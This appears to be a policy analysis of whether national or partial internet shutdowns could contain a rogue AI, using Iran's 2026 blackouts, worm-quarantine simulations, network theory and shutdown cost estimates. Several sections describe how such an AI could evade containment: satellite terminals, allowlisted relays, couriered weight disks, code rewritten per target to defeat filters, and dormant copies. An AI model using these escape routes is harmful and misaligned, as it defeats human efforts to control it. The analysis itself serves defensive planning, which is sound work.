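The measurements in the table are not strictly comparable. The Egyptian figure counts networks that outsiders could no longer reach, while the Iranian ones measure how much data moved. Counting reachable networks would have shown almost no disruption in Iran, because the routes stayed up.

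### Why a few gateways make it easier

Iran connects to the world through two gateways. One began as a network for universities and research, and the other belongs to the state telecoms company, which carries the vast majority of the traffic. A government in this position can cut the connection by giving orders to very few people, and it can punish them if they refuse.

In 2012 Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, counted how many firms in each country connected directly to foreign networks. It found only one or two in 61 countries and more than 40 in 32 countries. A single working gateway can carry traffic for the country's other networks, at least until it becomes congested, so a complete shutdown requires every firm to comply. If each firm had an independent 95 per cent chance of obeying an order promptly, the chance that all of them would do so would be 90 per cent with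 two firms and 13 per cent with 40 (0.95⁴⁰).

The Wire describes an American bill, never put to a vote, that would have let the government shut off the internet in an emergency. Even with that power, the US government would have to reach far more companies than Iran's does, and a global shutdown would also involve companies in every other country. Iran's success is therefore good evidence that some states can isolate themselves within hours, but it does not make a global shutdown much more plausible.

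### Satellite links

Satellite terminals bypass a country's internet gateways. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has worked in Iran for more than three years without a licence. People smuggle in the terminals and share their connections. In November 2025 a United Nations radio board urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering the system, to have the operator disable the terminals in Iran. The board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued.

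Iran has also used criminal penalties and jamming against Starlink. Possessing a terminal carries a sentence of six months to two years, or potentially death in cases of alleged espionage, according to UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026). An anonymous telecoms expert in Tehran told the outlet that the authorities jam signals, fake the GPS coordinates that new terminals need, and search for terminals with patrols and drones. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests*, a senior official claims that Iran disabled terminals in January but does not explain how. Madory says the jamming affected some urban areas, which suggests that it was only partly effective.

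Satellites kept few Iranians online. If there were 100,000 terminals and ten people shared each one, the terminals would serve about 1 per cent of a population of 90 million. Iran's government nevertheless expects satellite access to become a bigger problem. Gulf News' *Iran official says Starlink could cripple Tehran’s internet-control playbook* (2026) quotes the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, as saying that in the next crisis "we may be forced to cut electricity". In *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, Digital Impact Lab (2026) takes this as an admission that shutdowns depend on equipment the state physically controls.

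One satellite terminal might be enough for a rogue AI. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, it would take about nine days to send a terabyte of weights, but the AI could pass instructions between two groups of copies almost instantly. The threat of prison would not deter an AI, though it might deter a human helper. Unlike Iran, however, the United States could order SpaceX, an American company, to switch the service off. Shutting off other countries' satellites would require the cooperation of their governments.

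### Containing an AI without eradicating it

A shutdown that ends 99 per cent of a country's traffic is a success for a government trying to stop people from organising protests, but the remaining 1 per cent matters much more if the aim is to contain an AI. Suppose a country normally exchanges a terabit per second with the rest of the world. If half a per cent of that capacity survives, the remaining 5 gigabits per second is enough to send a terabyte of model weights abroad in 27 minutes.

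The AI would first need access to that capacity, which an Iranian-style allowlist gives only to approved users. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI on a home computer, but a smaller one for an AI that had broken into a bank or government office, since Iran reconnected organisations of these kinds. From 13 January, Madory saw traffic through the state telecoms company's own network rise and fall each day. This traffic was probably being relayed for approved people or services, and an AI could try to use the same kind of relay.

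Even a perfect shutdown would not delete a rogue AI. Vermeer concludes that all three methods could at most contain it and that people would have to eradicate it by other means. Copies that still had power would keep running and could act on any equipment within their local networks. Investigators would have to find them without email, shared databases or remote access to the infected machines.

Vermeer discusses one possible tool, a specialised AI that would spread from machine to machine and remove the rogue AI. He considers it speculative and warns that people might lose control of it too. The tool would need a network to spread. He suggests releasing it before shutting down the internet, but this would give the rogue AI more time to spread. If the shutdown came first, people would have to carry the tool to isolated machines by hand.

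Restoring the internet might also be difficult. Rothenberger and colleagues warn that the people repairing it could lack the email, payment systems and support sites they need. If both routing and DNS had failed, each might depend on the other to recover. Because reconnecting too early would undo the containment, the shutdown might have to last as long as the search. Iran kept most of its people offline for almost three months in 2026, but it could still buy goods from a connected world and used approved connections to keep some services running.

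Vermeer's analysis suggests that action planned jointly by governments is more promising. He argues that governments would have to rely mainly on fast local, regional and national responses, because the United States probably could not stop a global rogue AI alone. Several countries have shown that they can disconnect within hours, so a group of governments could in principle combine national shutdowns into a much larger one. That shutdown would be complete only when the slowest country had acted, and the AI could keep growing in any country that refused to disconnect.

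## Does isolating only part of the network hold back a capable AI?

Whether partial isolation holds back a rogue AI depends on what the AI can still reach in the open part of the network and how often a copy of it gets into the isolated parts.

### Islands, blocs and havens

Patchworks come in roughly three kinds, which differ in where the accelerators end up. A few organizations, such as hospitals or power companies, may be isolated while the rest of the network stays open. The world may split into a few large blocs, each well connected inside and nearly closed to the others. Or most of the world may close its connections while a few havens stay open.

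Isolating part of the network protects that part but takes little away from an AI outside it. A thousand disconnected hospitals, for example, hold hardly any accelerators. Isolating the big data centres would matter much more. But even if the five largest chip owners disconnected all their chips and cut off their customers, other owners would still have almost 6 million H100-equivalents, which could run more than 360,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at 16 chips each.

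Splitting the network into blocs would divide the chips very unevenly. Chinese companies own about a million H100-equivalents, which could run only about 63,000 copies of the AI. Ownership is only a rough guide to location, because American companies run data centres on several continents, and a split would start arguments over who controls them. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to function at global scale: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Some of these can be enough for it to survive in one region. A large bloc has most or all of them, so cutting off the bloc where the AI is running may protect outsiders but does little for the people inside.

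Havens have the fewest chips. One with a thousandth of the world total at the end of 2025 would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 1,260 copies. Even if only a small group had received the weights, authorities would find it extremely hard to verify that nobody had copied them further, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Shutting down the copies would also be difficult because no single party can enforce a shutdown on all agents once they have spread across many organisations, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

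A haven this small would be much less useful to a developer than to a rogue AI. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed would need about a year to perform that many. A mostly closed network could therefore slow developers a great deal while leaving a rogue AI somewhere to run.

### How much time a partial cut buys

Suppose a rogue AI is loose in the open part of a network, and the number of copies doubles every T days. Each copy now and then manages to install a working copy in the isolated part. Call this a crossing, and say that each copy makes c crossings a day on average. If there are N copies at the start, the expected number of crossings after t days is

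c × N × (T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1).

The first crossing comes at about the time this reaches 1. Now suppose people cut the traffic between the two parts by a factor of k, and crossings fall in proportion. The population then has to grow about k times larger before the first crossing. That takes log₂ k doublings, so

delay ≈ T × log₂ k.

A 99 per cent cut means k = 100, which gives 6.6 doublings. These take about a week if the copies double every day, and under seven hours if they double every hour.

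Growth cannot go on for long, though, because every copy needs chips. The haven with 20,000 chips would be full after about ten doublings from a single copy. Even all the accelerators sold through 2025 would be full after about twenty. Once the population has levelled off at M copies, it makes c × M ÷ k crossings a day, so the average wait for the next one is

k ÷ (c × M) days.

The wait is now proportional to k, so a cut ten times tighter makes the wait ten times longer. Previously, it added only 3.3 doubling times to the wait.

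| Cut in traffic | k | Delay if copies double every hour | Delay if copies double every day | Extra wait if the population has levelled off and would otherwise cross once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 day |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 hours | 3.3 days | 9 days |
| 99% | 100 | 6.6 hours | 6.6 days | 99 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |

A border is much more effective when the open part of the network has few chips, because the AI population stops growing sooner and at a smaller size.

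Nobody has measured the doubling time T for a rogue AI. To double its number of copies in an hour, an AI with a terabyte of weights would need machines ready to use and links of more than 2 gigabits per second. An AI that has to earn money and pass identity checks before it can rent each new cluster might take days or weeks.

The formula assumes that the cut comes before the first crossing, since afterwards there is nothing left to delay. It also assumes that the cut doesn't slow growth in the open part, although a real cut might, for instance by separating the AI from its customers or victims. Finally, it assumes that crossings fall in proportion to traffic, which is probably the weakest assumption for an adversary that can choose its route.

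### What travel restrictions did to epidemics

Epidemiologists have found the same logarithmic relationship for travel. Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues modelled 3,362 areas in 220 countries, joined by real airline and commuter flows, in *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). They fitted the model to the dates on which the 2009 flu reached new countries from Mexico.

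Air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40 per cent after the international alert. In the model, this delayed the virus's arrival elsewhere by less than three days on average. A 90 per cent cut would have delayed it by about two weeks. With a doubling time of four days, the formula gives similar delays of 2.9 and 13 days. Starting a strong restriction up to six weeks before the alert made little difference, and the delay stayed under 20 days.

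The gain was larger in countries that the virus reached after Mexico's own health measures had slowed its outbreak. A review, *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, lists a simulation with a similar but stronger effect. In the simulation, cutting travel by 90 per cent delayed the export of a case by 11.7 days, and cutting it by 99 per cent delayed it by 131.7 days. Under the logarithmic rule, the 99 per cent cut would have caused a delay of only about 23 days. The delay was probably longer because it outlasted the period of fast growth at the source.

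Data from a real pandemic are somewhat more favorable to restrictions. *Effectiveness of International Travel Controls for Delaying Local Outbreaks of COVID-19* (2022) covers 165 countries and finds that early controls delayed the first peak by five weeks on average. Those controls included screening and quarantine as well as closed borders, and governments that acted early may also have been more careful in other ways. Still, a five-week delay is useful, and border controls gain more time when the outbreak grows more slowly at its source.

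### How fast and how widely must filters act?

Computer worms are a closer comparison than flu. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code-Red infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly and how widely any filtering system would have had to act to stop it in *Internet Quarantine* (2003).

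In their simulation, each infected machine tried 10 random internet addresses a second. About 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. The researchers ran each case at least 100 times and recorded how many machines the worm had infected after 24 hours. They report the 95th percentile, so the worm infected more machines than the reported figure in only 5 per cent of runs.

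They first compared two methods in the ideal case, where every healthy machine took part. A blacklist, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, kept infections below 1 per cent only if it reacted within 20 minutes. This is because an infected machine needs about 12,000 tries to find a vulnerable one, which takes 20 minutes at 10 tries a second. If the blacklist blocks each infected machine sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. A content filter, which recognises the worm's code, could take up to two hours to react, because a single sample was enough to block every copy.

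Moore and colleagues also simulated filtering by only some networks, and found that the location of the filters mattered far more than the number of networks using them. They used a real map of 11,582 autonomous systems and a content filter with a two-hour reaction time. When a random 75 per cent of autonomous systems filtered traffic at the edges of their customers' networks, the worm still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 20 best-connected internet providers limited it to a minority of those machines, and filters at the top 40 kept it below 5 per cent. Those 40 providers were on 98.2 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines.

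When a faster worm made 100 tries a second, even filters at the 100 largest providers could not hold it below 18 per cent of machines, however quickly they reacted. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3 per cent of paths between whole networks that stayed open. They put the figure for paths between individual machines at 1.1 per cent. A rough calculation shows why so few open paths are enough. The number of infected machines would double about every 83 seconds with every path open and about every two hours with 1.1 per cent open, which still allows eleven doublings in a day.

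The simulation matches islands and havens quite closely. When thousands of organisations each guard the edge of their own network, the worm still has plenty of room to spread outside them. A barrier at the major crossing points covers nearly everything, but a fast-growing threat can still use whatever the barrier misses.

### Would removing the hubs break up the network?

Filtering at 40 providers worked because so many paths ran through them. In 2000, physicists made a more general claim about networks like this one, where most members have few links and a handful have very many.

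In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) removed networks from a map of 6,209 autonomous systems. Removing 2.5 per cent at random did not change the average length of the shortest path between the rest, but removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled it. Removing about 3 per cent, again those with the most links, broke the map into fragments. That was fewer than 200 networks.

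Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out why random losses do so little. Follow a link to the member at its end. To get any further, that member needs at least one more link, which makes two in total. Members with many links are also at the end of many links, so the average number of links found this way is

κ = (average of d²) ÷ (average of d),

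where d is a member's number of links. A large connected piece survives as long as κ is above 2. It follows that random removal breaks up the network only when the share removed exceeds

1 − 1 ÷ (κ − 1).

For the distribution of links that Cohen and colleagues assumed for the internet, κ is about the cube root of the number of members. With a million members, κ is 100, so about 99 per cent of them would have to be removed to break the network. κ is this large mostly because of a few hubs, which count heavily when d is squared. The same group's follow-up, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), finds that removing a small share of the hubs destroys the network. Communication suffers earlier, because paths become very long shortly before the network breaks.

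When organisations decide one by one to disconnect, the effect is closer to removing nodes at random than to attacking hubs. If the theory is right, an AI could still coordinate its copies across the remaining network even after most organisations had left.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) object in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that the real internet has no such hubs at its centre. A router can handle only so much data, so it can serve many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so engineers have a reason to combine traffic onto a few fast lines. As a result, the core consists of routers with few links, and the routers with many links are at the edge, where losing one affects only local users. Doyle and colleagues compared two model networks with exactly the same distribution of links per router. The one built on engineering principles carried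 more than 100 times as much traffic as the one with central hubs, and it kept working when they removed its most important routers.

The two sides were partly describing different things. Doyle and colleagues studied routers, while Albert and colleagues mapped whole autonomous systems. A large provider is one point on that map but has routers in many cities, so nobody can remove it by cutting one cable, though its managers can order filters across its whole network. The objection therefore weakens the case for physical disconnection more than the case for filtering. The result on 40 providers doesn't depend on the theory of hubs, since it comes from counting paths on a real map. But that map dates from 2001, before the big content companies built so many private links, so the top 40 providers might cover less today.

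Doyle and colleagues also write that the internet copes well when parts of it disappear, but badly when parts stay on under hostile control. Rogue AI copies on working machines would be a case of hostile control, so a network that routes around damage would keep serving them.

### How is an AI different from a worm?

A tight cap on bandwidth comes close to a real barrier to copying a trillion-weight model. The weights take up a terabyte, so sending them over a link of 1 megabit per second would take 93 days. The Code-Red worm was a few kilobytes long and would cross the same link in a fraction of a second. There are also far fewer places to run the model, because it needs at least 13 large accelerators, whereas Code-Red could run on any of 360,000 ordinary servers.

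This advantage disappears if the weights are already inside the island. Someone may have stored an open-weight model there years earlier, in which case only a small harness and some instructions have to cross. Isolation is therefore much more promising against a model whose weights one company has kept secret.

An AI might also split one copy between regions. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a hypothetical military agent that spreads pieces of its weights over machines in many countries. If people shut some machines down, the rest would reroute their work and place new pieces elsewhere. The agent would be hard to destroy one machine at a time, but it would depend on the links between regions. If those links were cut, neither side would have a whole model. The agent could avoid this by keeping a full set of weights in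 each region, but that would take as much memory as separate copies.

Another difference favours the AI, which can write new code for each target. The content filter had two hours because every copy of Code-Red looked the same. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changed its code for every machine, the filter would do no better than a blacklist, which had only 20 minutes.

A capable AI can also plan how it spreads. *Automatically Deducing Propagation Sequences* describes a model of local networks that warn one another about infections. An automated search found orders of attack that infected every machine despite the warnings. A defence that works against random spread may therefore fail against an opponent that knows how the defence works.

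An AI's ability to choose its route matters even more for the delay formula. If 1 per cent of traffic still gets through, a worm that tries addresses at random succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. An AI can instead look for an open route, such as a bank on the allowlist or a smuggled satellite terminal, and send everything that way. A 99 per cent cut in traffic might then reduce its crossings by only half, which would shorten the delay from 6.6 doublings to one.

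People can also carry data. A courier who delivers a one-terabyte disk in a day matches a link of 93 megabits per second, and network restrictions do not affect the courier. An AI with money would only have to find someone who is willing or who does not know what is on the disk. Smuggling the 13 accelerators would be harder, so blocking hardware at the border may be more useful here than blocking only data.

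Finally, Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI may leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people relax the restrictions. A stored copy uses no accelerators and sends no traffic, so investigators would have very little to detect.

### Patches and warnings

Isolation also hinders the people fighting the AI. After Code-Red, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw that the worm exploited, and thousands still had not done so after six weeks, even though they had a working internet. An isolated network that cannot download patches stays vulnerable for longer, and every machine on it may still be open to attack when someone brings in the first infected disk.

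One option is to leave isolated computers a narrow connection. *Internet Quarantines* (Schneier, 2010) discusses a proposal from Scott Charney of Microsoft that internet providers should quarantine infected computers and clean them before letting them back on. Some private networks already did something similar, moving computers without current patches to a restricted network where they could do little except download.

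Defenders can still get most of what they need over a link that is nearly useless for moving a large model. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-kilobyte warning takes less than a tenth of a second and a 100-megabyte patch takes 13 minutes, while a terabyte of weights takes three months. But the AI's own instructions are as small as a warning, so they would get through just as quickly. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that supplied software, so the channel for patches is an obvious target. Checking cryptographic signatures on every patch would help unless the AI had broken into the publisher.

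An inward one-way link would be safer still, but it would stop the island from sending warnings to others. If every island used one, none would learn from attacks on the others. Blocs have a related problem, because a government may refuse a patch from a rival. The AI could then use a flaw to enter one bloc weeks after engineers in another had fixed it.

Isolation may also cut defenders off from AI. The strongest models run in a few large data centres, so an isolated hospital or power company could use one only if it had its own copy and the chips to run it. A rogue AI in the open part of the network would not face this limit. If the network were split between blocs, the bloc with fewer chips would have the weaker defence.

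The value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. Bajardi and colleagues thought two weeks was enough to improve surveillance for flu but too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Software can be fixed faster, and Moore and colleagues assumed that highly motivated specialists would need at least 24 hours to produce and install a remedy. The 6.6-day delay from a 99 per cent cut would let well-run organisations patch a known flaw, but the experience with Code-Red suggests that most others would not patch it in time.

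### When delay becomes containment

Partial isolation can contain an AI if people remove copies faster than the copies multiply. This sets a time limit for removing each copy, like the blacklist's 20-minute limit. If the population doubles every T days, each copy makes a new one every T ÷ ln 2 days on average, or about every 35 hours if T is one day. If investigators find and stop each copy sooner than that on average, the population shrinks, and a leaky border may be enough.

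Restrictions inside the open part can give people more time. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how often each machine may contact new ones, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much trouble for most legitimate users. A similar slowdown for an AI would turn 35 hours into two weeks and make every delay in the table for a growing population ten times longer. To get those longer delays from the border alone, people would have to tighten it from a 99 per cent cut to one that lets through only one part in 10²⁰, which is unrealistic. Identity checks for rented chips and limits on large transfers work in the same way as the contact limit, because they increase T.

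If investigators cannot shrink the population but its hardware has run out, the border has to hold until they finish their search. The chance that no copy crosses in D days is

e^(−c × M × D ÷ k).

If the copies would cross once a day on average on an open network, and the search takes 60 days, a 90 per cent cut has about a 0.2 per cent chance of holding for that long. The chance rises to 55 per cent with a 99 per cent cut and 94 per cent with a 99.9 per cent cut. These odds are for one isolated bloc. If there are 100 blocs, each with a 94 per cent chance, at least one will almost certainly be breached, but the others are still protected as long as the breached bloc stays isolated from them.

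For these figures to hold, k must also describe the AI's best route rather than average traffic, the isolated part must contain no dormant copies, and the search must be able to reach the open part. If a haven refuses to let anyone search, D has no limit and a crossing will eventually happen. A cut of 99.9 per cent would still delay it by almost three years on average, which might be enough time to negotiate with the haven or build better defences.

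None of the cuts in the table delays an AI by more than about ten days if it is still doubling every day, has plenty of chips in the open part of the network and faces no effective search. If the AI runs on open weights that people everywhere have already downloaded, there may be copies on both sides before anyone closes the border. Closing it could then stop the two groups from working together, but each group would have to be found and removed separately.

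## What would an internet shutdown cost?

Nobody has measured the cost of a global internet shutdown, because there has never been one. The evidence comes from smaller shutdowns, mostly ones that governments imposed on their own people, and from a few large accidents. Most of these lasted hours or days, but a search for every copy of a rogue AI could take weeks, so how the cost changes over time matters as much as the cost of the first day.

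### Four ways to estimate the loss

The best-known method comes from West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. For a complete national shutdown, his formula amounts to

cost = yearly output × share of the year × internet's share of output × 2.54.

The multiplier of 2.54 covers the direct loss plus 1.54 times that amount for knock-on losses elsewhere. For a regional shutdown, West also multiplies by the share of the population affected. Using this method, he estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016 cost at least $2.4 billion in total. He left out lost tax revenue and damage to investors' confidence.

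The multiplier is weak because it comes from an estimate that each internet job supports 1.54 jobs elsewhere, which doesn't show that each lost dollar costs another $1.54. The formula also assumes that all digital output stops during the shutdown and that nobody makes up any of it afterwards.

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, starts from studies of economic growth, one of which found that doubling mobile data use raised yearly growth in output per head by half a percentage point on average. Deloitte divides such effects by 365 to get a daily loss and scales the result up to include fixed lines. In effect, it treats losing all data as the reverse of doubling it. The estimated daily loss per 10 million people is $23.6 million in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million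 in a poorly connected one.

These figures can understate the cost of a total shutdown, because the last traffic a country loses matters more than the average. Losing a tenth of traffic may only interrupt some video, while losing all of it also stops payments. Deloitte warns that the figures may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because they come from growth studies that cover long periods, and people can postpone a purchase until the next day.

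NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) is an online calculator that estimates the cost of a disruption from its country, type and length. It builds on West's method and a similar one from CIPESA, an African policy organisation. Most figures in the news come from COST, though NetBlocks describes its results as "rough estimates". They have the same weaknesses as West's method and depend on how recent the economic data is.

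The Internet Society (2025) tries to solve a different problem with its NetLoss calculator. Governments tend to shut down the internet during unrest, when output would probably fall anyway, so a simple comparison would blame the shutdown for both. NetLoss first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how output varies with the predicted length. The loss is

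effect of one day × output per day × number of days × share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type.

This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by making a new shutdown more likely. That is doubtful, since elections can unsettle investors and an earlier shutdown may have driven firms away. The last term is also odd because it makes a total blackout look cheaper in a year when other shutdowns happened to be blocks on single apps.

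In an Internet Society example, ten days without internet in India would cost about $83 million, or 0.03 per cent of the country's output in that time. That figure is in purchasing-power dollars, which count Indian output at roughly three times its market value, so the cost at market value would be even lower.

### One day for 340 million people

Deloitte's figure for a highly connected country can be applied to one of 340 million people, about the population of the United States:

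34 × $23.6 million = $802 million a day.

American output is about $31 trillion a year, or $85 billion a day, so this loss is 0.9 per cent of output. Deloitte's example of a highly connected country loses 1.9 per cent. The American percentage is lower because output per head in the United States is about twice the average for Deloitte's group. At 1.9 per cent, the American loss would be $1.6 billion a day.

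West's method gives a much larger estimate. He put the internet's share of the American economy at 6 per cent, which becomes about 15 per cent with the multiplier.

| Basis of the estimate | Share of daily output lost | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| NetLoss, using the share in the Indian illustration | 0.03% | $25 million |
| Deloitte, fixed sum per head | 0.9% | $0.8 billion |
| Deloitte, share in its own example | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
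| West | 15% | $13 billion |
| For scale: a fall like Britain's in the first Covid-19 lockdown | 25% | $21 billion |

The highest estimate is about 500 times the lowest, even without the last row. The last row is included because it comes from a real stoppage. British output in April 2020 was about a quarter below its February level, while many people could still work and shop online.

All the estimates probably understate the cost of a total cut that lasts more than a few days. In a regional shutdown, a firm that loses its connection can send someone to the next town to get online, and its customers can buy from a competitor who is still connected. Neither is possible if everyone is offline. The methods also count the digital economy as only one part of the economy, although much of the rest now depends on it. For example, a supermarket's bread sales count as ordinary retail output, but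 the shop may order the bread through a website.

### The latest totals

Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries cost the world $19.7 billion that year. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of the total, followed by Venezuela and Myanmar with about $1.9 billion each. Top10VPN calculated the total with COST. The site reviews and recommends VPNs, which help people get around blocks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

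Almost a fifth of the total, $3.73 billion, depends on Top10VPN's decision to treat a Russian restriction as an outage. Russia let only about the first 16 kilobytes load from many Western websites, and Top10VPN calls its cost figure a high-level approximation. The yearly totals also vary widely, from $24.6 billion in 2022 to $7.7 billion in 2024, partly because Top10VPN stops counting a social media block after a year.

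There is no full-year total for 2026 yet, but several estimates cover Iran's two long shutdowns. Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026) reports an estimated cost of more than $780 million for January. The estimate, which also used COST, came from Simon Migliano of PrivacyCo, who has led research at Top10VPN.

Iran International's *اینترنت، معیشت و میلیاردها دلار زیان؛ روایت ۸۸ روز خاموشی* gives a NetBlocks cost estimate of $3.287 billion for the 88 days from 28 February. That is $37.4 million a day, the same rate that Migliano gave for the earlier period, so the calculation assigns the same cost to the 88th day as to the first.

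Iranian officials gave similar estimates of direct losses. In RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*, the telecommunications minister puts the daily cost to the core of the digital economy at $35 million, and Afshin Kolahi of the Chamber of Commerce puts direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day. Reports differ on Kolahi's total once indirect losses are included. RFE/RL reports a further $70 million to $80 million in indirect losses, while Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*, relaying Reuters, reports a total of nearly $80 million. The lower total is more likely, because Kolahi compared the daily damage to four bridges at about $20 million each. Using the lower total, Iran International calculates a loss of $6.2 billion to $7 billion for the 88 days.

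Iran also shows a problem with Deloitte's grouping of countries by the share of people online. Shafaq News reports that 79.6 per cent of Iranians were online at the end of 2025, just above the 79 per cent at which Deloitte's highest group began in 2016. For 90 million people, that group's figure gives a cost of $212 million a day, and the middle group's gives $59 million. The lower estimate is more sensible given Iran's actual income.

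None of these estimates describes a country with no network. Ynetnews' *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout* reports that Iran's domestic network still carried banking and local messaging. The government claimed that online sellers had moved to Iranian apps, but people in the trade said the audiences there were far smaller. Kolahi said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses were at risk of losing their jobs.

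Iran's authorities tried to limit the damage by selling internet access to businesses and academics. A spokesman for the country's Guilds Chamber objected that a shop gains little from a connection if its customers have none. Exceptions therefore have to cover many people to prevent much of the financial loss, and that makes the shutdown less effective at containing an AI.

### What failed in real outages

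At about 5 a.m. on 8 July 2022, the Canadian company Rogers lost its mobile, home internet and business networks. Engineers upgrading the network had removed a filter, and a flood of routing information then overwhelmed the central routers. The outage affected more than 12 million customers and lasted about 26 hours for many of them. Interac, which handles Canada's debit payments, relied on Rogers, so debit cards stopped working even in shops that used another internet provider. People paid by credit card where they could, or in cash.

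During the outage, many Rogers customers could not call 911. Canadian phones can normally use another company's network in an emergency, but Rogers' towers were still transmitting, so phones stayed connected to them and the calls failed. Rogers' engineers also relied on the failed network to manage it, and they needed about 14 hours to find the cause. Some kept in touch using competitors' SIM cards.

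Tonga lost far more on 15 January 2022, when a volcanic eruption broke the only cable linking its roughly 100,000 people to the rest of the world and the cable to its outer islands. For the first few days, satellite phones were almost the only way to reach the country. Operators then set up a slow satellite service for calls and basic data. Money sent by relatives abroad is worth more than 40 per cent of Tonga's output, and banks and transfer offices could not pay it out without a connection. A repair ship restored the international cable after about five weeks, but the domestic one took around 18 months. The eruption also destroyed homes and crops, so nobody can say how much of the economic damage came from the broken cables.

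A much smaller fault caused wide disruption on 20 October 2025. Two automated processes at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, interfered with each other and deleted the address record for an important database in northern Virginia. Banks, messaging apps, games and a British tax website failed, although the internet was working normally. Engineers restored the record within three hours, but a backlog of servers waiting to restart extended the outage to about 15 hours. CyberCube, a firm that models risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million.

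In all three cases, people recovered by using parts of the network that still worked. Rogers' staff borrowed competitors' connections, Tonga used satellites, and Amazon's engineers could still reach their machines. A global shutdown would remove most of these options, so restarting the whole internet would probably take longer than these recoveries did.

### Which services need the public internet?

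Many essential services run on private networks, which exchange data only among approved members. But a private network often uses the same cables, routers or phone company as public traffic. Cutting those cables would disable the private network too, though withdrawing routes between networks might leave it working.

| Service | Private part | Part that often needs the public internet |
|---|---|---|
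| Payments | Links between banks and card companies | Shop terminals, banking apps |
| Emergency calls | Phone companies' own networks | Calls through internet apps, some location data |
| Hospitals | Monitors and records kept on site | Cloud records, pharmacies, insurance claims |
| Logistics | Some port and warehouse systems | Bookings, customs forms, tracking |
| Power grid | Control links to power stations and substations | Electricity trading, weather forecasts, many small solar systems |

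Card payments can continue for a while if terminals are set to accept them offline and collect the money later, though someone then bears the risk that the customer can't pay. Sweden's central bank has pressed banks and shops to enable offline payments for essential goods during disruptions of up to seven days. In a longer shutdown, people would need cash, but cash machines can dispense it only if they can connect to a bank.

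Hospitals can treat patients with paper records, but more slowly. In February 2024 Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, disconnected its systems after a cyberattack. In a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals the next month, 74 per cent said the disruption had affected patient care and 94 per cent said it had affected their finances. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals had to borrow money because insurers were not paying them.

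Manual work can partly make up for the loss of computers. In June 2017, malware disabled most of the computers at the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days. Its chairman later said that volumes had fallen by only 20 per cent because staff did so much by hand. But staff took some bookings over WhatsApp on their own phones, which they could not have done during an internet shutdown.

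Power grids are among the better-protected services. In February 2022, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut remote monitoring for about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but the turbines kept generating under automatic control. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. An internet shutdown should not black out a country immediately, though faults would take longer to find and repair.

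### How the cost grows with time

COST and West's formula assign the same loss to each day of a shutdown. A 60-day shutdown in the United States would cost about $48 billion using Deloitte's fixed amount per person and nearly $800 billion using West's formula. The actual daily loss would probably start lower and then rise.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each firm can work offline until its stock, cash or paper procedures run out, and these limits range evenly from zero to S days. By day t, a share t ÷ S of the firms has stopped, so the total loss is

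t² ÷ (2 × S) days of the firms' combined output.

If S is 20, the economy loses 0.6 days of output in a five-day shutdown, 2.5 in a ten-day shutdown and 10 in a twenty-day shutdown. Until every firm has stopped, doubling the length of the shutdown quadruples the loss. After that, each day adds a full day's output to the loss.

Supply chains make losses rise faster as a shutdown goes on, because a firm can stop when its supplier does. Deloitte cites the closure of two General Motors parts plants, which stopped work at more than 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants. It also cites a study of a ten-day internet outage at car-parts makers in the American Midwest. The estimated loss was more than $65 million, most of it towards the end of the ten days.

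In 2025, Jaguar Land Rover shut down its own systems after a cyberattack and made no cars for about five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss at £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations. Many were small suppliers that began to run out of cash while they waited for orders.

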